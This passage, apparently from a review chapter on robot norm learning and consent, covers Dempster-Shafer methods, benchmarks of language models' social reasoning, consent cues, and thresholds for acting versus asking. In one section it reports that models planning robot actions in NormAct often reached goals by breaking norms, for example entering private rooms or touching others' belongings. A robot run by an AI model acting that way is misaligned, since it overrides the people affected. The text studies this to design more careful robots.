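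The experimenter acted as the partner and based the answers on earlier studies of human norms. The experiment shows that a robot can collect norms this way in under a minute per room, but not how good busy librarians' answers would be. Ayub and Wagner left it to later work to have a robot act on the norms.

A robot that learns norms by asking can break one before it learns it. Pepper filmed a bathroom to work out what sort of room it was, and only then learned that it was not permitted to watch there. Ayub and Wagner's system deleted the images after learning from them, but that would have done little to reassure a person using the bathroom. A robot needs a few cautious norms from the start, such as keeping its camera off behind a closed door until somebody says otherwise.

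A cook who did not want Pepper to film her could still object, even if the partner had said that filming in the kitchen was fine.

### Combining what people say

People also state norms without being asked, as when a nurse says, "Don't move the patients' things." Philosophers call such statements normative testimony. They are more informative than conduct because the speaker says what people ought to do, but the robot must decide how much to trust each speaker and what to do when speakers disagree.

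Olson and Forbus built this kind of learning into the system that stores each norm in its own record. The system first uses a norm's wording to give the action a status. "Should", "must" and plain orders such as "Walk in the hallway" make an action obligatory, "should not" makes it impermissible, and "can" and "may" make it optional. Olson and Forbus read "can" as optional because they expect speakers to be as specific as possible, so someone who thought the action was obligatory would have used a stronger word.

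The system puts a weight of 0.9 on the status and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, so that no speaker's statement counts as certain. It then combines the statements with Dempster's rule, a standard way of merging evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory. The rule multiplies each part of one statement's weight by each part of the other's, discards the contradictory combinations, and scales up the rest so that they add to 1.

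In the greeting card example, a nurse tells the robot, "You don't have to clear the cards away." This means that clearing them isn't obligatory, but it could still be either optional or forbidden. Dempster-Shafer theory can assign weight to those two possibilities together without dividing it between them. A visitor who wants room for her flowers then says, "You should clear those cards away." Suppose the robot gives the nurse's statement a weight of 0.8 and the visitor's a weight of 0.5.

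| | Visitor: obligatory (0.5) | Visitor: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse: not obligatory (0.8)** | Contradiction: 0.40 | Not obligatory: 0.40 |
| **Nurse: uncommitted (0.2)** | Obligatory: 0.10 | Uncommitted: 0.10 |

Without the contradiction, the weights add up to 0.60. Dividing each weight by 0.60 gives 0.67 for "not obligatory" and 0.17 each for "obligatory" and "uncommitted". The interval for "not obligatory" is therefore [0.67, 0.83], so the robot can be fairly confident that nobody requires it to clear the cards. The interval for "forbidden" is [0, 0.83], because nobody has said it mustn't. The robot would do best to leave the cards alone, since it has neither a duty nor clear permission to move them.

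Unlike the rule for observations, Dempster's rule gives the same result whichever statement comes first, but that result doesn't show how much the statements conflict. In Olson and Forbus's example of eating on the bus, about 99.8% of the combined weight is contradictory. The system discards that weight and scales up the remaining 0.2%, which is why the intervals are so narrow. A designer should record the discarded share, because it is a much better sign of disagreement than the width of the interval.

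The rule also assumes that the statements are independent. If one person says the same thing three times and the robot counts each as new evidence with a weight of 0.9, its belief rises to 0.999. Someone could mislead it by repeating themselves, so it should count each speaker once. It should also never give anyone a weight of 1, because that person would then override any number of people with lower weights who disagreed.

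Choosing the weights is harder. Olson and Forbus used 0.9 for everyone, but people don't always say what they think. A junior nurse might tell the robot to clear every table because her manager is listening. Human listeners can allow for this by imagining what they would say in her position. A robot has no similar experience to draw on, so its designers would have to estimate the initial weights.

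A robot that relies on testimony learns only what people on the ward believe, even if the testimony is perfectly reliable. They may believe something unfair, such as that nobody needs to ask patients with dementia before going through their drawers. The robot can use that belief to predict what the staff will do, but it needs limits on its own conduct that don't depend on what they believe. The cards also belong to the patient, so no amount of testimony from nurses counts as her consent.

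### What large models know about norms

A robot can get norms from a large model before it has met anybody. Researchers first tried to collect norms explicitly. NormBank (Ziems et al., 2023) contains more than 150,000 norms tied to particular situations, and a program can look up the ones that seem relevant. Models trained on huge amounts of text and images have since learned many of the same norms, so recent tests mostly check whether the models apply them.

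Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, tested whether models can recognise the right action. They wrote 1,853 questions about first-person videos of everyday life, and each question offered five possible next actions. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video, it scored 22.1%. Rezaei and colleagues examined answers to 100 questions and found that the models had mostly seen the scene correctly but reasoned badly about the norms.

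Those models are now old, and the answer key is open to dispute. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *NoRA* that people frequently disagreed with EgoNormia's answers, especially because the answers neglected safety and coordination. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the action marked as best was about cleaning up later and ignored the immediate danger from the mower. Such disagreement is hard to reconcile with the human score of 92.4%. Perhaps people can pick the intended answer from a list even when they think a better action is missing.

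Li and colleagues therefore removed the list. A model watches a short clip and must propose reasonable next actions, the visible facts that matter, and the reasons that connect the two. People annotated 190 of the 1,420 clips. The score is the cube root of the product of three measures: how well the model's actions match the annotators', how well its facts match theirs, and whether it attached the right facts and reasons to each action. Because the measures are multiplied, a model can't score well by suggesting a sensible action for bad reasons.

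The 12 models often suggested plausible actions and noticed relevant facts, but they missed other reasonable actions and gave the wrong reasons. GPT-5.4, which Li and colleagues used to annotate further clips, scored 0.55 out of 1 against the human annotations. Two people who annotated the same 20 clips did not fully agree either, with agreement of 0.81 on the possible actions but 0.61 on which one to choose.

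The reasons behind a norm matter for consent because they affect what a robot does next. A robot waiter might leave a customer's plate alone because the plate is hot, when the reason should be that the customer is still eating. The robot would be right at first, but it would take the plate as soon as the plate cooled, even if the customer hadn't finished.

### Following norms that nobody mentions

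Choosing or describing a good action is easier than behaving well in the middle of a task. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes in which a robot could reach its goal either by following an unstated norm or by breaking it. The norms included waiting in a queue, leaving other people's belongings alone and staying out of private rooms. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned the robot's actions from a first-person view and an ordinary instruction.

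The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they completed the task by breaking the norm. Zhao and colleagues then gave the models hints, first naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, and then stating the rule itself. Compliance rose to 43.9% with the category and 63.8% with the rule. Compliance with the norm of staying out of private rooms rose from 0.7% with no hint to 71.3% with the rule stated.

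Describing the relevant parts of a scene helped Gemini 3 Pro much more than supplying norms did. The model followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes unaided and in 24.5% when it also received five norms from NormBank. When it instead received a human-written description of the relevant objects, people and positions, with no norm stated, it followed the norm in 67.1%. Apparently, the model had already learned most of the norms but failed to identify which parts of the scene made them relevant.

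The description was a strong hint, though, because whoever wrote it had already decided which facts were relevant. Zhao and colleagues also didn't check whether the five norms from NormBank suited the scene. Looking things up did help GPT-4o in Rezaei and colleagues' test, where worked examples from similar situations raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%. Such examples may be more useful than general norms.

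Newer models are very good at following norms that someone has stated. One set of 100 episodes in *LUDIUS*, the benchmark for household robots, follows a Korean family during Seollal, the Lunar New Year, and tells the model the family's customs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 succeeded in 87% of the episodes and GPT-6 Astra in 85%, compared with 37% for the much older GPT-4o. Reversing the rules, for example by having children served before elders, made almost no difference. Seven models passed a combined 57 cases under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those when the rules were reversed.

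These results fit with the low scores in NormAct, because the family's customs were explicit and the norms in NormAct were not. The models in *LUDIUS* are also newer, so some of the gap may have closed. For now, the safest way to use a large model is probably to let the people in a place tell it their rules. A household can do this in a few minutes, but a delivery robot that enters fifty buildings a day would have to notice many norms without help.

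### Ratings of robots themselves

Most of these tests use norms for people, but *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of robots' actions. People looked at simulated home scenes containing one of three robots and rated nine actions, including vacuuming, carrying warm food and starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). They also explained their ratings.

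Language models that read a description of the scene predicted the ratings badly. The best of the five, GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A small neural network trained directly on the ratings reached 0.42. Doğan and colleagues then trained a system to correct GPT-4o's predictions using the raters' explanations, for example that the robot was too close to people or that someone was busy. This raised the correlation to 0.57, compared with about 0.47 for similar corrections without the explanations.

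Explanations clearly improve the predictions, but each one came from the person whose rating the system was trying to predict. Someone who says "there is a child next to the robot" has already revealed much about their rating. A robot in a home would have to ask for the explanation, and it could usually ask for the rating at the same time.

Doğan and colleagues wanted their system to rely on the language model when people would agree and to use explanations when they would not, but it could hardly tell these cases apart. On the larger set of scenes, the best classifier predicted disagreement with 56% accuracy and human evaluators with 45%, where guessing would give 50%. On a smaller set with about 15 ratings per scene instead of three, the best classifier reached 64% and people 50%. If people can't predict when others will disagree about a robot, designers shouldn't expect the robot to predict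 it from how a room looks.

### Wrong lessons and their signs

A robot that learns by watching can mistake common conduct for approved conduct. If ten office workers take milk from a colleague's carton, the robot's belief that this is permitted rises to 0.65 under the 2017 rule, which counts each worker's action as an endorsement. Olson and Forbus's system avoids this mistake for spoken evidence because it has a separate entry for prevalence. It can learn that people rarely talk in lifts and not conclude that talking there is forbidden.

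If people stop doing something when the owner walks in, or apologise when caught, that is a sign that the behaviour isn't approved of, even if it is common. Another sign is that people do one thing but say another when the robot asks. In that case, the robot should go by what they say, at least for anything that affects somebody else's body or belongings.

A robot can also impose the habits of a majority on everyone else. Olson and Forbus treat a norm as established when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. If a designer used that threshold with the 2017 rule and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a hospital robot would treat removing patients' headwear before a scan as permitted after 16 patients in a row accepted it. Suppose the next patient wears a headscarf for religious reasons and refuses. The midpoint drops to 0.82, but it rises back above 0.9 after six more patients agree. The robot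 then treats removing headwear as permitted again, and the next woman in a headscarf also has to object.

The numbers don't record who refused, so they can't show whether refusals come from the same people or from people with something in common. Designers should look for both patterns. The robot could then learn a separate norm for that group, but it would still have to ask each person, since not everyone in the group will feel the same. Large models can have a similar bias from their training and testing. Rezaei and colleagues, for instance, note that all their annotators were from the United States.

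Norms for people may not suit robots. A person who walks into a public bathroom and glances around does nothing wrong, but when Pepper did the same, it made a recording. Rezaei and colleagues also wrote 11 questions about videos from a robot's point of view. People got 8 right (73%), compared with 92.4% on the videos of human life. The questions were few and deliberately hard, so this is only a hint that norms for robots are less settled. A clearer sign would be people accepting an action from a human cleaner but covering themselves, turning away or asking what the camera is for when a robot does it. Ratings of actual robots, like those Doğan and colleagues used, are better evidence here.

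Finally, the robot may learn a correct norm but assign it to the wrong place, as the agent in the library doorway did. Designers can suspect this when the norms learned for neighbouring rooms become oddly similar, or when the robot has evidence about an action in a room where nobody performed it. Norms can also change with the occasion, so a robot waiter that learned how to behave at a wedding party would disturb guests at a wake in the same restaurant.

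Sarathy and colleagues' format lets a designer give each source a weight that reflects, among other things, how reliably the robot can identify the context. If a robot can't tell which of two equally likely rooms a doorway observation belongs to, it could give the observation a weight of 0.05 in each room instead of 0.1. It could also ignore the observation and start learning once it is inside, because it doesn't have to learn from every person it passes.

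## Reading signals and deciding whether to act or ask

Even if a robot waiter has learned that a restaurant's norms allow it to clear plates once customers have finished, it still has to work out whether a particular customer has. This may be unclear if, for example, she has left her plate a third full and untouched for five minutes while telling a friend a story.

### Five kinds of cue

A consent cue is a word, gesture, posture or arrangement of objects that shows what other people may do. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish five kinds.

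| Kind of cue | At the restaurant | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Granting | The customer lays her knife and fork together and pushes the plate away | Take the plate |
| Denying | She puts a hand over her glass when the robot brings the wine | Not pour |
| Withholding | She lowers an open palm and says "not yet" | Back off and return later |
| Revoking | She asked the robot to keep her glass full, but now says "no" | Stop refilling it |
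| Conditional | She will have more only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec | Check the bottle first |

A robot waiter that recognised only yes and no would mishandle "not yet" when offering wine, because it would either pour the wine or never come back. To interpret a plain "no", a robot also needs to remember what the customer said earlier. She is refusing this glass if she has given no earlier permission, but if she asked for refills at the start of the meal, she is probably cancelling that request.

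The robot also has to know which act a cue refers to. If a customer puts a hand over her glass, the robot can't infer anything from that about her plate. Sarathy and colleagues point out that a customer who says "not yet" is not postponing her consent to having wine poured over her.

Customers also give cues by accident. One may put her cutlery in the "finished" position without thinking and then grab her fork when she sees the waiter coming. The robot should go by the fork, because the customer picked it up in response to the waiter. When cues conflict, following the refusal is generally safer, since leaving a plate on the table a little longer does hardly any harm.

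### Indirect requests

A customer who tells the waiter she has finished her meal may be asking for the bill and for someone to take her plate, although she has mentioned neither. Linguists call this an indirect speech act, in which the speaker intends something other than the literal meaning of the words. People often speak this way to be polite.

*Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) represents each convention for interpreting indirect speech acts as a rule of the form "if someone says u in context C, they intend i", with an uncertainty interval. For example, if a customer tells a waiter "I could use some water", the interval for "bring me water" is [0.9, 1]. If someone says it to a friend while exercising together at a gym, the interval is [0.35, 0.65], and the speaker more likely just wants the friend to know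 they are thirsty.

To learn such intervals from data, Wen and colleagues asked 163 people online what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Could I have some noodles?" The answers contained 25 different intentions. In a second experiment, 37 people on a university campus imagined being in a restaurant or at a friend's house, either as a waiter or not. They read five sentences and ticked every plausible meaning from a list of six. The researchers then applied the norm-learning algorithm that Sarathy and colleagues had used for libraries and boardrooms.

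The table shows some of the results for "Can you get some noodles?" when the listener is a waiter.

| Possible meaning | Share who ticked it | Learned interval |
|---|---|---|
| Get me some noodles | 84% | [0.57, 0.84] |
| I want to order noodles from you | 62% | [0.45, 0.72] |
| May I have noodles? | 27% | [0.19, 0.46] |
| Cook me some noodles | 27% | [0.02, 0.29] |

The last two meanings have the same share but very different intervals. The algorithm gives more weight to later answers, so the difference probably comes from the order in which it processed the participants. A robot could therefore learn to favour one meaning over another for no good reason.

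Wen and colleagues keep only the rules whose interval midpoint is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 leaves 115 rules, and one of 0.81 leaves six. The researchers expect a robot with more rules to ask for clarification more often, presumably because it has more possible meanings to choose from. But the 0.81 threshold removes every rule for "Can you get some noodles?", an ordinary way to order. It would be better to keep the most likely meaning and repeat the order back to the customer, as human waiters often do.

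Refusals can be indirect too. In one example from *LUDIUS*, a resident tells the robot "I don't drink that anymore", and the correct response is to put the drink back in the fridge.

### Signals from people who are busy talking

Restaurant customers usually want to deal with the waiter without interrupting their conversation. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots*, studied how customers might do this when the waiter is a robot. The researchers asked 24 people, mostly students, to have coffee with two potential employers, played by actors. Each participant wore an augmented-reality headset that showed a robot waiter moving around the table. The robot was a humanoid, a robot dog, a serving cart or a drone. A hidden operator controlled it.

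The participants had to communicate 13 things to the robot, such as "go away", "stop" and "collect that cup". They did this once while doing most of the talking and once while mostly listening, which produced 624 responses. About 95% of the responses included a look, 85% a gesture and 34% speech. Only 0.6% included a facial expression, although the headset may have made people's faces harder to read.

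People used speech in 42% of their responses when they were leading the conversation and in 26% when they were listening. A speaker can pause their own story to talk to the robot, but a listener would have to interrupt a potential employer.

For each message, Lyu and colleagues calculated an agreement rate, which is the chance that two responses picked at random are identical. The rates ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. The highest was for sending the robot away, where 48% of responses consisted of a look and a dismissive wave. The rate for an emergency stop was 0.04. This low rate makes people seem more different than they were, because a raised palm with the word "stop" counted as a different response from a raised palm alone. Participants reported raising a palm in at least 42% of the emergency responses.

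The same gesture could also mean different things. Participants often pointed an open palm across the table to ask the robot to serve their partner a drink, and they used the same gesture to ask it to collect their partner's empty cup. A robot can tell the two requests apart if it knows whether it is carrying a full drink. Leaning back is harder to interpret. Sarathy and colleagues describe it as a sign that a customer is ready for the waiter to take the plate, but some of Lyu and colleagues' participants leaned away from a robot that was rushing towards them. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether any cues signify consent in every situation, and these results suggest that few do.

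When the robot asked for a rating that participants were supposed to withhold, 10% reported giving no signal at all. If a robot asks to take a customer's plate and she carries on talking without answering, it should therefore treat that as "not yet".

Designers also need to consider where the robot's cameras point. People held their hands below table height in 31% of their responses to the robot dog, and above their heads in 13% of their responses to the drone.

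The participants were trying to communicate and had been told to assume that the robot could recognise any signal. The study therefore shows how people address a robot deliberately, but it is weaker evidence about customers who push a plate away without thinking about the waiter.

### Take the plate, ask, wait or leave it

The robot can take the plate, ask, wait for a clearer sign, or leave the plate alone. The best choice depends on how sure it is that the customer is willing and how bad each mistake would be.

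Suppose, for illustration, that taking a plate the customer still wants does 10 units of harm, interrupting her to ask does 0.5, and taking the plate when she is willing does none. If p is the probability that she is willing, the expected harm of taking the plate is 10 × (1 − p). This equals the harm of asking when p is 0.95, so the robot should ask unless it is more than 95% sure that she is willing. The expected harm of taking the plate is 1 at 90%, twice that of asking, but only 0.2 at 98%.

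A robot should act without asking if its confidence that the person wants the action is at least 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for a mistake. Suppose the penalty for asking is 0.5. If the penalty for pouring unwanted water is 1, the robot needs to be only 50% sure. If the penalty for an unwelcome hand on the shoulder is 100, it needs to be 99.5% sure.

Leaving the plate also has a penalty if the customer wants it gone. If that penalty is 1 and p is the probability that the customer wants the plate taken, the expected penalty for leaving it is p. This is lower than the 0.5 penalty for asking when p is below 0.5. The robot should then leave the plate when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.95, and take the plate when p is above 0.95.

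Waiting can be better still. Suppose the robot is 80% sure, waiting two minutes carries a penalty of 0.1, and there is a 60% chance that the customer will show what she wants in that time by picking up her fork or pushing the plate away. The robot then has to ask only in the other 40% of cases, so the expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 for asking immediately.

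These calculations treat p as a known number. If the robot has little evidence, a range of probabilities that the customer is willing describes its uncertainty better. One cautious rule is to find each option's highest expected loss within that range and choose the option for which it is lowest. Asking has an expected loss of 0.5 throughout the range.

| Interval | Midpoint | Worst cost of taking | Worst cost of leaving | Choice |
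|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.96, 0.98] | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.98 | Take |
| [0.94, 1] | 0.97 | 0.6 | 1 | Ask |
| [0.35, 0.45] | 0.4 | 6.5 | 0.45 | Leave |
| [0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 | 8 | 0.6 | Ask |
| [0, 1] | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Ask |

The first two intervals have the same midpoint, but the robot takes the plate only when the interval is narrower. The third and fourth also share a midpoint, and the robot again asks when the interval is wider.

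A robot with little evidence learns more from asking, because the answer helps it interpret the same cues at later tables. The width therefore matters, although using only the midpoint may be reasonable for a single plate.

### A prediction of consent is not consent

Suppose a restaurant's records show that 97% of customers who haven't touched their plates for ten minutes want them cleared. According to the calculation, the robot should take all these plates. But the customers haven't done anything to permit it. The calculation only predicts what they would decide, and Renzo distinguishes this from responding to a sign that they have decided.

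*Initiation Safety* (2026) similarly criticises robots that start conversations. Many of them calculate a score for how engaged a person seems and speak when the score passes a threshold, as if that were permission. The paper proposes that the robot first make a small, silent, easily reversed movement, and speak only if the person's response authorises it.

A robot waiter could likewise stop its hand before reaching the plate and wait for the customer to nod, instead of relying on its prediction that they want the plate taken. The hand should stop well away from the plate, because some people would give up their food rather than keep a waiter hovering.

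The main reply to the objection is that custom lets people do some things without asking. Human waiters often take finished plates unasked, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the customers, who know the custom and can keep a plate by holding on to their fork or saying so. The custom gives the waiter permission to take finished plates, and the prediction only helps to establish whether a particular plate is finished.

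This reply is convincing for plates, but it covers only acts that custom allows. Sarathy and colleagues list other acts for which a robot waiter might need a cue, including refilling a glass, picking up something a customer has dropped, moving bags and chairs to clear a path, and giving a friendly touch on the shoulder. Custom probably allows a waiter to pick up a dropped napkin, but it doesn't usually allow one to move a handbag.

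Before calculating anything, the robot should therefore check whether the customer has refused and whether custom allows the act without asking. If custom doesn't allow it, the robot has to ask even when it is 99% sure the customer would say yes, except in the narrow cases of presumed consent.

### How often people want a robot to ask

Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues (2026) recommend in their title, *If It's Safe, Don't Ask*, that robots skip the question when an action is safe, and their subtitle links involving users in risky behaviours to less frustration. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people preferred a robot to act on its own in low-risk household tasks but wanted more control as the risk rose. One of their high-risk examples is preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Both papers fit the calculation, in which a more serious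 mistake raises the threshold for acting without asking.

People's preferences also depend on what they are doing. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) reports that people often wanted robotic furniture for older users to get confirmation before it moved or closed a drawer, to avoid surprises and injuries. But they welcomed help they hadn't asked for when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication. At other times, they preferred the furniture to wait for a request.

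A robot that waits for people to ask for help may not be asked. According to *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), some participants hesitated to ask a robot for help, which made their performance and experience worse. But six participants said that help that comes too soon can be annoying and make the work less efficient, and that an expert might want the robot to wait longer. A robot could wait briefly before offering help, then wait longer with anyone who turns its offers down.

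Repeated questions probably annoy people more than a single one. In *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*, Gucsi, Nguyen and colleagues model a person's frustration as depending on recent interactions, so that a robot can account for it when deciding whether to act or ask.

This idea can make the robot waiter more willing to take a plate without asking. Suppose it has already asked the customer two questions, and a third would carry a penalty of 2 instead of 0.5. The penalty for leaving the plate is never more than 1, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Taking the plate is better than leaving it whenever p is above 10/11, or about 91%. The robot now takes plates when p is between 91% and 95%, where it would previously have asked, so the customer has less protection because the robot has already questioned her. To prevent this, a designer could keep the threshold for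 taking plates at 95% however many questions the robot has asked. The robot would then leave more plates on the table as the customer grew frustrated.

How people give their answers also matters. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that took orders and served people, who could press a button to give it feedback. In a trial with 133 people, it completed 43 of 50 tasks, including 8 that it recovered after feedback. People interacted with the robot more because of the button, but they reported less anxiety than in an earlier experiment without it. Only 36 people filled in the questionnaire, so this is modest evidence that people mind interventions less when they start them themselves and need only one action.

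A robot can also combine several questions into one. In the *LUDIUS* benchmark, when a resident says "Take care of the dining table", the robot asks whether to clear only the dishes, move the documents too, or wipe the table. Its rules require the robot to ask before it throws anything away, changes a device's settings or touches anything private. For other tasks, the robot can often correct a mistake afterwards.

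### Telling a coach about a date

A robot can need consent to speak as much as to touch, and it can't take back what it has said. In an online study, *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven showed 200 people four videos of a client, a human coach and a robot assistant. The client had already given the robot access to an activity tracker. The robot used heart rate, movement and the client's calendar to infer that the client had exercised on Friday morning and that a date on Tuesday might have involved "an intimate activity". It told the coach both things in every video.

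The videos differed in whether the robot first explained its inferences to the client, whether it asked permission to share them, and whether it spoke up without a prompt from the coach. Participants imagined being the client and rated from 1 to 7 how appropriately the robot treated their privacy.

| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Spoke unprompted | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
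| No | No | Yes | 2.77 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 |

Participants gave much higher ratings when the robot had asked permission. Explaining the inferences without asking permission made no significant difference. These participants clearly didn't think that agreeing to let a robot collect information also allowed it to pass the information on.

Nilgar and colleagues tested only four of the eight possible combinations of the three features. The robot asked permission only in the video with both other features and the video with neither, so the experiment can't rule out that the way those two features were combined affected the ratings. Permission seems a much more likely explanation. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, also found that people trusted a robot more when they had more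 control during a conflict, while its explanations had no significant effect.

Nilgar and colleagues then asked when the robot should request permission. Ninety-nine people wanted it to ask only beforehand, while they were alone with it, 100 wanted it to ask both beforehand and during the session, and one wanted it to ask only during the session. The preference for asking beforehand makes sense, because asking "May I mention Tuesday night?" in front of the coach already reveals that something happened.

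In the videos, the robot let the client approve everything, nothing or individual items by number. This is a good way to limit interruptions, since the client can decide about the exercise and the date separately in one private conversation. If something new comes up during the session, the robot can usually leave it unmentioned and ask afterwards, because staying silent about a date does little harm, while a mistaken disclosure could be far worse than losing a plate of food.

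### Watching for a change of mind

A customer may nod when the robot asks to take her plate, then notice a last potato and want to keep it. The robot has to keep watching her while it acts, and it should need much less evidence to stop than to start. Suppose we rate the harm of carrying on against her wishes at 10 and the harm of a needless pause at 0.1. The robot should then pause whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that she is objecting.

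Some objections are easy to recognise, such as a raised palm, the word "wait" or a hand that grabs the fork. When the robot in Lyu and colleagues' study was about to spill a drink, people most often looked at it and held the drink. A robot waiter should therefore let go of a plate if it feels someone pulling on it, as long as the plate won't fall.

The robot can't count on people reacting quickly. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), people reacted to almost 98% of a coffee-making robot's errors, but they took 19 seconds on average. The times varied so widely that a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. People would probably react faster to someone taking their food than to a badly made coffee. Even so, a robot that lifts a plate and turns away within three seconds may be gone before the customer objects. It could lift the plate slowly and keep it within reach for a moment.

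A robot should not treat a smile alone as consent. A customer who smiles as the waiter takes her plate may be willing to let it go, but smiling was also one of the most common reactions to the coffee robot's mistakes. The robot should be especially cautious if the customer was reaching for her fork.

Reluctance is harder to detect than refusal. When a robot asks to take a customer's plate, she might pause for a long time and then say "I suppose so", with her eyes on the plate and her fork still in her hand. She has given permission, but her behavior suggests she would rather keep eating. The robot doesn't need to know why she is hesitating. It can offer to come back in ten minutes, so that she can easily keep the plate without refusing. If she then tells it to go ahead, it should take the plate, because asking a third time would pressure her to change her answer.

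## When a yes is not valid, and who else must be asked

A robot can recognise a yes correctly and still lack valid consent. Suppose a care-home resident with dementia says "yes, dear" when a robot offers to help her change her blouse, because she mistakes its voice for her daughter's. She has not agreed to let a machine undress her. Her roommate has not agreed to be in view of the robot's camera.

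### What makes consent valid

The person who consents must have the capacity to decide, meaning she can understand the relevant facts, weigh them and express a choice. She must decide voluntarily, without threats, deception or undue pressure. She must also have the relevant information and be free to change her mind.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time. Haklidir points out that this model suits data processing but not the physical actions of robots. In the talk *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, Lintvedt (2022) quoted the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who lists capacity separately and adds the scope of consent and how people signal it.

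A restaurant customer who gives up her plate nearly always meets these conditions, so a robot waiter does not need to check them. Any of them could fail with the resident, and the robot can only partly check each one.

| Condition | What the robot can check | What the care home must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Whether she answers the question it asked, and answers the same way when it rephrases | Which decisions she can make, at what times of day, and who may make the others |
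| Voluntariness | Whether it has asked repeatedly, is blocking her way or is already touching her | Whether a human carer will help her if she refuses the robot |
| Information | Whether it has shown her what it will do, and whether she can name it or point to it | Who can see the camera's pictures, and how to explain this to her |
| Withdrawal | Whether she says "stop", pulls away or becomes distressed | Who comes if the robot stops halfway, and how she can refuse it for good |

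A person's capacity to consent depends on the decision. The resident may be able to decide whether she wants help with her blouse, but not whether her daughter may watch her through the camera. According to the HRI Value Compass, focus group participants questioned whether patients in nursing homes can give informed consent to the collection and use of their data. There is much less reason to doubt a resident's consent to help with dressing.

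The robot should not try to assess a person's capacity to consent by itself, because someone who is confused can still answer fluently, and someone who answers slowly may only be hard of hearing. If the person's answers don't fit the question, the robot should fetch a carer.

Whether a care home resident decides voluntarily depends mostly on the home. If she has to wait three hours for a human carer whenever she refuses the robot, her yes is weak evidence that she accepts it. Berzuk and colleagues describe a similar problem for the parents of an autistic child, who may have to accept a company's terms in full or do without a robot they think the child needs.

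Dementia also undermines the freedom to withdraw consent, because a resident who has forgotten that she agreed can't decide to change her mind. The robot should ask each time before giving intimate care, even if she said yes that morning. If her daughter has legal authority to approve help with washing, that approval lets the robot offer help, but it doesn't show that the resident is willing now. The robot should stop if the resident pushes its hand away. Human carers sometimes have legal authority to continue with care that a person resists, but they should be in the room and make that decision themselves.

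### When to ask again

Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when a robot should renew consent. The score is a weighted sum of four numbers between 0 and 1. In one example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The robot nurse delegates medication to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot give it to the patient, and three hours pass in between.

| What the number measures | Value | Weight | Contribution |
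|---|---|---|---|
| How irreversible the action is | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Time passed (3 of at most 8 hours) | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Length of the chain (3 of at most 5) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| How ambiguous the patient's words were | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| **Total** | | | **0.495** |

The total is above the threshold of 0.45, so the bedside robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead.

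The values and weights are illustrative, and the score can miss an obvious problem. If the robot nurse gave the medication itself straight away, the score would fall to about 0.34 and the robot would not ask, even though "daily care" would be no clearer about pills. Haklidir's framework would still catch this case because it separately checks whether the patient authorised that type of action. But the score does not measure whether she understands the question or feels under pressure.

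Haklidir also requires robots to ask again before any irreversible action, whatever the score, and counts physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible. The robot would therefore have to ask the resident before every touch. That seems right for washing and dressing, but asking again doesn't help if she lacks the capacity to make the decision. In that case, the care home has to name someone who can make it.

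### The case against informed consent to robots

Lintvedt doubts that even people without dementia can meet the conditions. In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction*, she argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or impossible to obtain because a robot's intentions and capabilities are so complex. She thinks people could often say "yes" or "no" without being able to give truly informed and free consent, and she questions whether consent is an appropriate concept for robots.

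Berzuk and colleagues explain why information may not be enough for valid consent. They begin with medicine, where a patient has to understand what the doctor says. For example, a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

Valid consent is harder to get with a social robot because its design can undermine what people have been told about it. People respond to faces and lifelike movement from infancy, and adults attribute feelings even to a moving stick. Someone who knows that a robot feels nothing may still react as if it did. A robot's appearance can also mislead people about what it can do. For example, it may close its eyes but keep filming through a camera elsewhere on its body.

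Berzuk and colleagues call the match between a robot's appearance and its abilities "design congruence", and the match between what the user believes and what is true "perceptual congruence". They argue that every social robot lacks some of both because it has to simulate feelings or understanding that it does not have.

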